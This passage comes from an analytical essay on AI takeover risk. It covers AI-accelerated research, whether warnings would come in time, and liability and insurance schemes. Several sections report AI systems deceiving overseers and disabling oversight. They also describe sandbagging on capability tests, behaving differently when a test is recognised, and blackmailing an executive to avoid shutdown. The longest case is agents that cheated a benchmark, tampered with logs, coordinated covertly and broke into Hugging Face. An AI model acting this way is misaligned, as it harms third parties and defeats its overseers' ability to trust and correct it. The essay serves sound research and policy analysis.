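METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is harder to train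 one this way to choose a promising research question.

Even on the original tasks, one doubling of the time horizon can represent more progress than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For the systems, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress can therefore speed up or slow down while the usual chart still shows a straight line.

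Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which is a clear acceleration but far more gradual than foom. The index depends on which tests exist, and most of them reward answers that a computer can check.

Outsiders may also notice a change late because developers keep their newest models private. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He says this interpretation no longer holds once the company's unreleased models are included.

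### AI systems that speed up AI research

The best evidence on those unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their main result, as quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

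METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Most of that help came from systems assisting human researchers, and little from systems working entirely alone.

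Infobae also lists reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speedup might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but said nobody could tell exactly by how much.

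Staff opinion is a poor substitute for the missing evidence. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey's sample size and question framing.

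OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but in only 35% of those that involved launching one.

These are large gains for seven months, but they start from a low level. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than METR's tasks. He finds that the length of task an agent can complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. His comparison is a strong reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand to an agent. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous agents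 are, because an agent that fails half its assignments may still succeed at an attack it can try many times.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, which continues even if outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute don't grow. The threshold resembles the one in Fermi's pile, because each improvement in AI has to lead to another at least as large.

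Their estimate multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first, the return to research, at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

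To see how far AI was from this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which works out at 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to about 0.6 of a further point, then to ever smaller gains until the effect dies away.

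The fourfold gain is probably too high, which would put the true figure below 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect has been growing. The later staff polls, if accurate, would suggest a higher figure. According to the Indian Express, employees reported twice the gain from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling would exceed 15% per point unless the newer model scored at least five points higher. These polls can't establish that anyone has crossed the threshold, but better data could easily change the answer.

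The other inputs are also rough. Cunningham and colleagues had no figures for how developers divide their research budgets and almost no direct evidence for the middle quantity. In a July note about the work, published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might end early. AI may improve some parts of the training process and leave others unchanged. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total needed. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Better algorithms may also need larger experiments, and developers can't build data centres as quickly as they can write code. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least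 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up in narrow skills than across all skills. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while remaining mediocre at messier work. That would fall short of foom as Yudkowsky described it, but programming is also the skill an agent needs to break into computers.

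People cannot tell from the speed of AI progress alone whether feedback from AI self-improvement has crossed the threshold where it becomes self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that feedback can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid below it. In its model, developers who share improvements can push the industry past the threshold even when none of them would cross it alone. A runaway acceleration might then not come from any single system, and a regulator who examined each company separately could miss it.

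## Whether warning would come in time

Anyone who defers action until evidence appears relies on the evidence appearing, people with power believing it, and enough time remaining for them to act. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance of timely warning is 73%. In the main example of the two-period model, waiting was the better choice only if that chance exceeded about 82%, which would require about 94% for each condition.

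### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers can err by acting on thin evidence or by waiting too long for better evidence, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". It is severe partly because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so nobody can offer the numerical assurances that older safety-critical industries often have to provide. Developers also keep their most capable systems, and much of what they know about them, to themselves. Bengio and colleagues published their survey in February 2026 using evidence from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the break-ins of the following summer.

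Tests can also mislead when no model is engaging in deception. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training language models to sound warm and empathetic made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. The models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did, so a regulator who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference.

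### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had similarly said that any approach should rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI.

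Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and many of them work for or receive funding from companies that new rules would affect. Companies also choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues add that five of the essay's seventeen authors had industry ties that the essay did not list. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't settle whether a high standard of evidence is the right one.

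More usefully, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register their largest models, document their tests or report serious incidents. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a bad reason to postpone a reporting rule, because the reports would reduce that ignorance.

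Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, by their count, the United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI. They also say voluntary disclosure is likely to fall short, because lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opponent in court could use the documents against them. Without a legal duty to keep records, an engineer who notices a problem may have good reason to mention it only in conversation.

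Some people object that such measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take several of the costliest steps. Others fear that reporting rules would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. Their reply assumes that policymakers read incident reports calmly. Hanson complains that vague fears drive regulation, and a public list of alarming but harmless incidents could add to those fears.

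The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They have also recommended agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular findings, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still work together. The camps still disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it imposes heavy restrictions.

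Any such standard is hard to apply to takeover. Uuk and colleagues rate studies partly by whether their findings would hold outside the laboratory, and none of the 19 they reviewed did well on this. They suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties ever could. Researchers cannot responsibly give a system a real opportunity to seize power to see whether it would. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every type of risk. Taken too far, this advice would exempt any claim from scrutiny if it were frightening enough. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether researchers have run the best tests that are safe to run, and what those tests found.

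### Why a misaligned system might behave well

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. A system could do this without malice. Suppose it has an aim its developers did not intend, and understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if they find out. While it is weak, open resistance would fail and end any chance of achieving that aim. Behaving well keeps it running and may lead people to give it more authority. Once resistance would succeed, the system no longer has this reason to behave well.

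If a misaligned system behaves well during the early period, its overseers cannot tell it apart from a system with the intended aims by watching it. This also makes a clean test result weaker evidence. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and a test never raises a false alarm and exposes 80% of the misaligned systems that don't recognise it. If misaligned systems never recognise the test, passing lowers the chance that the system is misaligned to about 1%. If they recognise it half of the time and behave well whenever they do, passing lowers the chance only to about 3%. If they always recognise it, the chance stays at 5%.

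The best reply is that this plan requires several abilities that are unlikely to arrive together. A system has to understand its own situation, tell tests from real use, conceal its reasoning and judge when it is strong enough to act. A system with only some of these abilities should make mistakes, and might lie clumsily or rebel too soon. If progress is as gradual as Hanson expects, people should see many failed deceptions before they face a successful one.

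This reply is persuasive about the first few warnings but weaker about later ones, because developers respond to each failure by training it away. Training might remove the unintended aim, or only the signs that people had noticed. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising attempts to evade oversight can lead models to produce outputs that get past the monitors. A fall in detected lies could therefore mean that models have become either more honest or better at lying.

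### What tests found in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have caught models deceiving people in many experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to achieve a goal at all costs, disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

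In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, 16 leading models each played an email assistant at a fictional company. In one scenario, the assistant learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Most of the models threatened to expose him in at least some runs. The researchers then asked one of them, Claude Opus 4, to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The scenario was contrived and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a real office. They do suggest that a model's behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

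In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common. So some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, though the researchers could not say how much.

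In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models recognize when they are being tested. They showed models 1,000 records of prompts and conversations from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. The models in these experiments are now well behind the best available. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that models can often detect a test and that this makes the results less trustworthy. It added that models finding loopholes in tests had become a leading concern for test designers.

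More recent figures come from METR's study of AI agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of that study, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Of the 44 incidents of misbehaviour METR analysed, about 25 involved deception, and five involved actions that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The summary also cites an Anthropic document about an agent that widened a margin of error to make a result it had obtained by cheating look plausible.

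Few of the 44 incidents could have survived a closer look, which is encouraging. But METR could count only the incidents that somebody had found, which excludes any deception that fully succeeded. The number of lies that overseers catch is therefore a minimum for the total, and nobody has a good estimate of how many they miss.

Uuk and colleagues found more evidence for strategic deception than for any other property they examined, with seven separate assessments, but still called it only "weakly plausible". A model that lies in a staged scenario may be pursuing a goal, or it may be continuing the kind of story the prompt suggests. They also point out that striking results attract attention and failed attempts to find deception do not, so their sample probably exaggerates the danger. The two studies they found on autonomous replication had conflicting results.

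The first condition for waiting looks partly met, because evidence that models can deceive has appeared well before any model could take over. But it is much harder to tell whether a particular model would deceive its overseers when it mattered, and the tests that might show this are becoming less reliable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into computer systems. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the others. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from the safety group Redwood Research, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. They communicated through an unauthorised message board. According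 to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Start of the period that OpenAI defined as the incident |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
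| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attacker, even though OpenAI had access to every agent's records. OpenAI identified them 13 days after the start of the period it later chose to examine. The agents may have begun misbehaving earlier, since the Redwood Research edition of the investigators' report covers events from 26 June.

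The outside account comes from two METR researchers and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The agents behaved as if they wanted a better score, and nothing in that motive concerns power over people.

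This finding is reassuring about the agents' aims, but it also fits the theory that almost any aim can give a system reasons to seek access and avoid interference. Hundreds of agents broke into another company because doing so might help them in a test. A more ambitious aim would have given them more reason to break in.

The investigators also found that the agents' own records were not fully reliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Anyone waiting for warning signs in an AI system's logs would have to consider that the system might have altered those logs.

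At least one agent took no part, though about 700 others joined in. On the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader quotes a passage in which this agent describes another agent's activity as malicious. If copies of a model can disagree in this way, large conspiracies may be harder to sustain than Kokotajlo feared. But a refusal warns people only if the agent reports what it has seen or somebody reads its reasoning.

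Other incidents came to light even more slowly. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its own models on 30 July, and that they had happened in tests going back to April. The public therefore did not learn of the earliest one for about three months, after an embarrassing incident at a rival company had prompted someone to look. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also probed American government websites during the summer.

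### Whether people believe the warnings

People can see a near miss as evidence that the system almost failed, or that it held. In experiments published by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley in 2008, participants, including NASA staff, rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck nearly as highly as one whose mission had gone well. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before it broke apart on the tenth.

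The AI incidents of 2026 can easily be read as reassuring, because the agents did limited damage, people stopped them, and the motive was almost comic. Even people who accept the facts disagree about what they mean. Breakthrough Journal, for example, published doubts about the agents' volition.

Many people have nevertheless become more worried. In February, Yoshua Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that people could no longer deny the risks completely now that evidence was appearing. Bengio was already worried, so his opinion is a weak test of whether warnings persuade doubters. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is a better test because he used to doubt the danger and now takes it seriously.

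In early October, the journalist Robert Wright told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a new anxiety in Washington was mostly due to the summer's events with the OpenAI agents. Shapira also credited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. If Shapira is right, some of the change came from one person's actions rather than from new data about AI systems. Warnings like Coxon's can persuade people quickly, even when they are false.

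Wright doubted that much would follow. He thought the companies' new pledge to police themselves would have little substance, and guessed that a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would mainly help candidates look active before an election. His guess may be wrong, but a legislator can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still not know which rule to support, or may prefer an easy gesture.

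Early warnings about AI takeover have not so far made the public ignore later ones, as Hanson feared they would. After years of such warnings, people still paid attention to what happened in the summer of 2026. That attention could fade if similar incidents become routine and none causes serious harm.

### Whether enough time would remain

After a warning, people have to find out what went wrong before they can fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive anyone, and whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause. METR acknowledges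 that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner.

Six days at OpenAI's offices was far less than that. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong still criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law compel companies to admit them after a serious enough incident.

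At the current pace, AI systems change a lot within months. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, as the recent trend suggests, it grows by about 70% during a three-month investigation and 64-fold during the two years a parliament might need to pass a law. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and the trend may not last, but a remedy that takes two years would apply to systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

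People who favour waiting can fairly claim that 2026 went much as they would have hoped. AI systems misbehaved in real settings, and researchers could study the details. Nobody lost control of anything important for long. Companies paused some of their work, politicians took an interest, and sceptics reconsidered while AI systems were still far from able to take over a country. On this reading, q is fairly high and will stay high as long as systems improve in small steps.

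A less comfortable reading is that the warning came by luck. The agents attacked a target that was able to notice the attack and willing to announce it, and a small firm or a hospital might have done neither. They also left a record of tens of thousands of messages, and their goal was trivial. No safeguard ensured any of this, and people can't count on it next time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

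That prediction is probably too strong, because systems with different developers and different flaws will keep making mistakes, and more people are now looking for them. But the incidents do not support a high value of q for the danger that matters most. They show that people can catch agents that are careless about concealment, and a system capable of a takeover would presumably be more careful. The speed of detection is therefore a better basis for predicting the next warning than the number of warnings so far. To support their case, people who want to wait need a serious incident that a developer finds in its own systems within hours, before any victim does, and they do not yet have one.

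## Liability and insurance

Legislators who doubt that a warning will come in time may still not know which precautions to require. They could instead pass a short law that makes developers pay for the harm their systems do and carry insurance to cover it. Developers would then have to work out which precautions are worth their cost, and insurers would have to price the remaining danger. Hanson favors liability and insurance for the danger that cars and planes pose to bystanders, and he has designed a version for AI takeover.

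### Leaving the details to developers and insurers

A developer that trains a risky system earns the revenue if all goes well, while strangers bear much of the loss if it goes badly. Economists call such a loss a negative externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Governments can do this for climate change by taxing carbon, because they can measure emissions and estimate the damage per tonne, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI project in that way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, expects that victims will often be able to trace a harm to a particular AI system, so courts can make its developer pay afterwards. He therefore prefers liability to both taxes and detailed regulation in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

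American courts usually apply a negligence standard, under which victims must show that the defendant took too little care. That is hard to show for a frontier model, because experts do not agree on what proper care would be. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless, so the court does not have to settle that question. Weil adds that negligence law only pushes companies to adopt well-established precautions, whereas a strictly liable company also gains from inventing better ones.

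Compulsory insurance ensures that somebody can pay for harm, and it gives the insurer a reason to study the danger. Car insurers offer discounts to safe drivers, and *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that insurers could tie an AI developer's premium to safety standards and certification. An insurer can also refuse to cover a system it thinks too dangerous. This is useful because the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. A premium charges developers now for a distant loss that the optimists among them would otherwise ignore.

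Liability suits people who want to postpone detailed rules, because a jury judges a system after a particular failure, with evidence about what went wrong, while a regulator has to judge it before anyone has seen it fail. Economic theory gives this approach some support, since Gans found that liability often works better than advance restrictions. But after an AI takeover, there might be no working courts to hold anyone liable.

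### Hanson's foom liability

Hanson's *Foom Liability* presents his scheme as a compromise between people who disagree about the odds. He wants a policy that would bring large benefits if the risk of foom is high and impose little burden if it is low. He argues that foom requires many things to go wrong together, so there should be many lesser incidents, in which only some of them do, for every disaster. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but be unable to do widespread damage. If owners had to pay heavily for these incidents, and more the closer they came to disaster, they would also have reason to avoid the conditions that lead to the worst case.

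Each part of the scheme has a legal precedent. Courts already apply strict liability to unfamiliar dangers, such as using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, because they find it hard to say how much care is enough. They add punitive damages when similar harms often escape any penalty. Governments require insurance when a harm could exceed what the responsible person owns. Hanson combines these in a formula for the damages, D:

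D = (M + H)F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than 1, both of which legislators would choose. N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

1. The AI was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It had a wide scope of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
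6. Its values had changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Suppose a general-purpose AI agent runs a company's purchasing. The agent steals from a supplier and lies about it, and its supervisors negligently fail to notice. The supplier loses $9 million, so H is $9 million, and five of the conditions apply. If M is $1 million, the company owes $320 million when F is 2 and $2.43 billion when F is 3. If none of the conditions applied, it would owe $10 million. If all eight applied and F were 3, it would owe about $65.6 billion.

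The fixed sum M matters when an AI does something alarming but causes little damage. If the same five conditions were met but the AI did almost no harm, the company would still owe $32 million or $243 million. Victims who received all of this money would profit greatly from being harmed, and Hanson added in 2024 that much of it should go to a more diffuse recipient.

Hanson hopes that people who accept the design can limit their argument to the values of M and F, but much of the original disagreement would return there. In the example, raising F from 2 to 3 multiplies the damages by more than seven, and someone who thinks foom almost impossible would want F close to 1. Many AI products in 2026 also meet some of the conditions in ordinary use, because they act as agents and have a wide scope of tasks. At F = 3, the damages for an honest mistake by one of them could be nine times the usual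 amount, with no sign of misalignment. Legislators could fix this by giving deception and resistance more weight than agency.

Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the foom debate, gave the plan qualified approval: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition, but without it a developer could move its riskiest work to a country that lacks the rule, and a takeover that began there would spread to other countries.

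### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Weil also relies on near misses, but he would base the penalty on the size of the catastrophe that a system risked. Ordinary compensation can deter harms that a company or its insurer can pay for. Other harms would be so large that they would bankrupt the company or leave no working court to enforce a judgment. To deter these, Weil would have courts award punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused one of them.

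He imagines an AI that manages a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough willing participants, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its overseers, including another AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

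The expected penalty equals the expected loss only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing an expected loss of $2 billion, and courts would have to raise the award to $20 billion to make up the difference. At one in a hundred, the award would have to be $200 billion, which few companies could pay. The penalty was supposed to solve the problem of damages too large for developers to pay, but the rarer near misses are, the more it has the same problem.

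American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which a victim could seldom prove against an AI developer. They also resist awards far above the harm done. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and Hanson's damages of $2.43 billion are 270 times the harm. Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples and that legislation could change the rules. A statute could drop the requirement of malice, but defendants would probably still challenge awards of this size under the Constitution.

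Weil concedes that it is hard to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. He answers that any programme to reduce AI risk has to make such an estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how much to spend. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it does not help a jury choose between a risk of 0.2% and one of 0.002%, which would change the award a hundredfold.

### Government as insurer

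In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes making developers pay before anything goes wrong. He criticises Weil's plan because courts would estimate the risks case by case and inconsistently, and because developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make their systems safer. He also doubts that smaller harms will always show which systems could cause a catastrophe.

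Under Weil's scheme, a developer would owe the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the losses from any resulting disaster. With his numbers, a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion would mean a fee of $2 billion, due even if no incident followed. The developer would also know in advance which dangers it had to reduce to lower its fee.

The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including those who work for the developers. Trout wants to encourage honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answers and predict what others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted. A developer would still be tempted to understate the danger, so officials could ignore its experts' answers when they set its fee.

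Part of the revenue would pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which favors work that many companies find useful by giving a larger public subsidy to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If ten developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $100 million, including a $90 million subsidy, but if one developer gave $10 million, it would receive no subsidy.

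The survey can draw out experts' honest opinions, but it can't fill gaps in their knowledge. If experts put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere between 0.02% and 2%, the fee in the example could be between $200 million and $20 billion. Trout wants fees to depend on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. He criticises older nuclear fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave operators little reason to improve safety. An AI fee based on computing power alone would have the same flaw, so the survey would also have to consider each developer's safeguards.

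| Scheme | When the developer pays | What sets the amount | If no near miss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | After a limited harm | A formula that counts eight conditions | The developer pays only its insurance premiums |
| Weil | After a limited harm | A jury's estimate of the catastrophe risked | The developer pays only its insurance premiums |
| Trout | Before a large training run | A survey of experts | The developer pays the full fee |

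### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Private companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could cost far more than they could insure. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay after an accident and requires operators to show that they can pay up to the limit.

US nuclear operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors share the excess, up to $158.0 million for each reactor. With 95 such reactors, these two layers of cover totaled $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now puts the pool above $16 billion in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In Europe, governments provide part of the cover. *Unbounded Harms,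 Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention's three tiers, which are at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

Trout regards the American system as a success, partly because of the insurers. There had been too few accidents to price the risk from past claims, so the insurers modelled how an accident might happen and sent specialist engineers to inspect the plants. They also pooled their money in a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers. Had they competed, each would have had less reason to pay for research or inspections that also helped the others. The nuclear industry formed its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which shares good practice and inspects its members. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal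 regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

For AI, Trout proposes strict liability that falls on developers alone, with a cap and compulsory insurance. The liability would apply to events that cause a catastrophe "or easily could have". He defends the cap by arguing that a company can never pay more than it owns and that nobody could afford unlimited cover. He also thinks that raising the limit far above about $200 billion would make developers less active rather than more careful.

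Weil thinks less AI activity may be the right result. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system of any given ability safe, so developers or their private insurers should bear the risk of the largest disasters. The damage from a nuclear accident can far exceed a liability cap. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which the American insurance pool could easily cover. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, more than ten times the American pool. The damage from a takeover would be far above any cap, so the nuclear system is a better model for pooled insurance and inspections than for limits on liability.

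The nuclear case is also weak evidence that liability can replace rules. The federal government licensed reactors from the beginning, so nobody has seen how safe the industry would have been under liability and insurance alone. Trout himself does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation.

The comparison with nuclear energy has other limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Nuclear operators can share the cost of an accident at one reactor because the others keep running and their owners can still pay. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and a flaw common to their systems could ruin all of them at once.

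### Whether liability can deter a takeover

Nobody could collect damages after a successful takeover, and the damage from even a smaller disaster could exceed what a developer owns. Developers are now rich enough to pay for a great deal of harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's value was expected to top $1 trillion when it sold shares to the public. But shareholders can still ignore much of the danger, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but its shareholders expect to lose only $10 billion.

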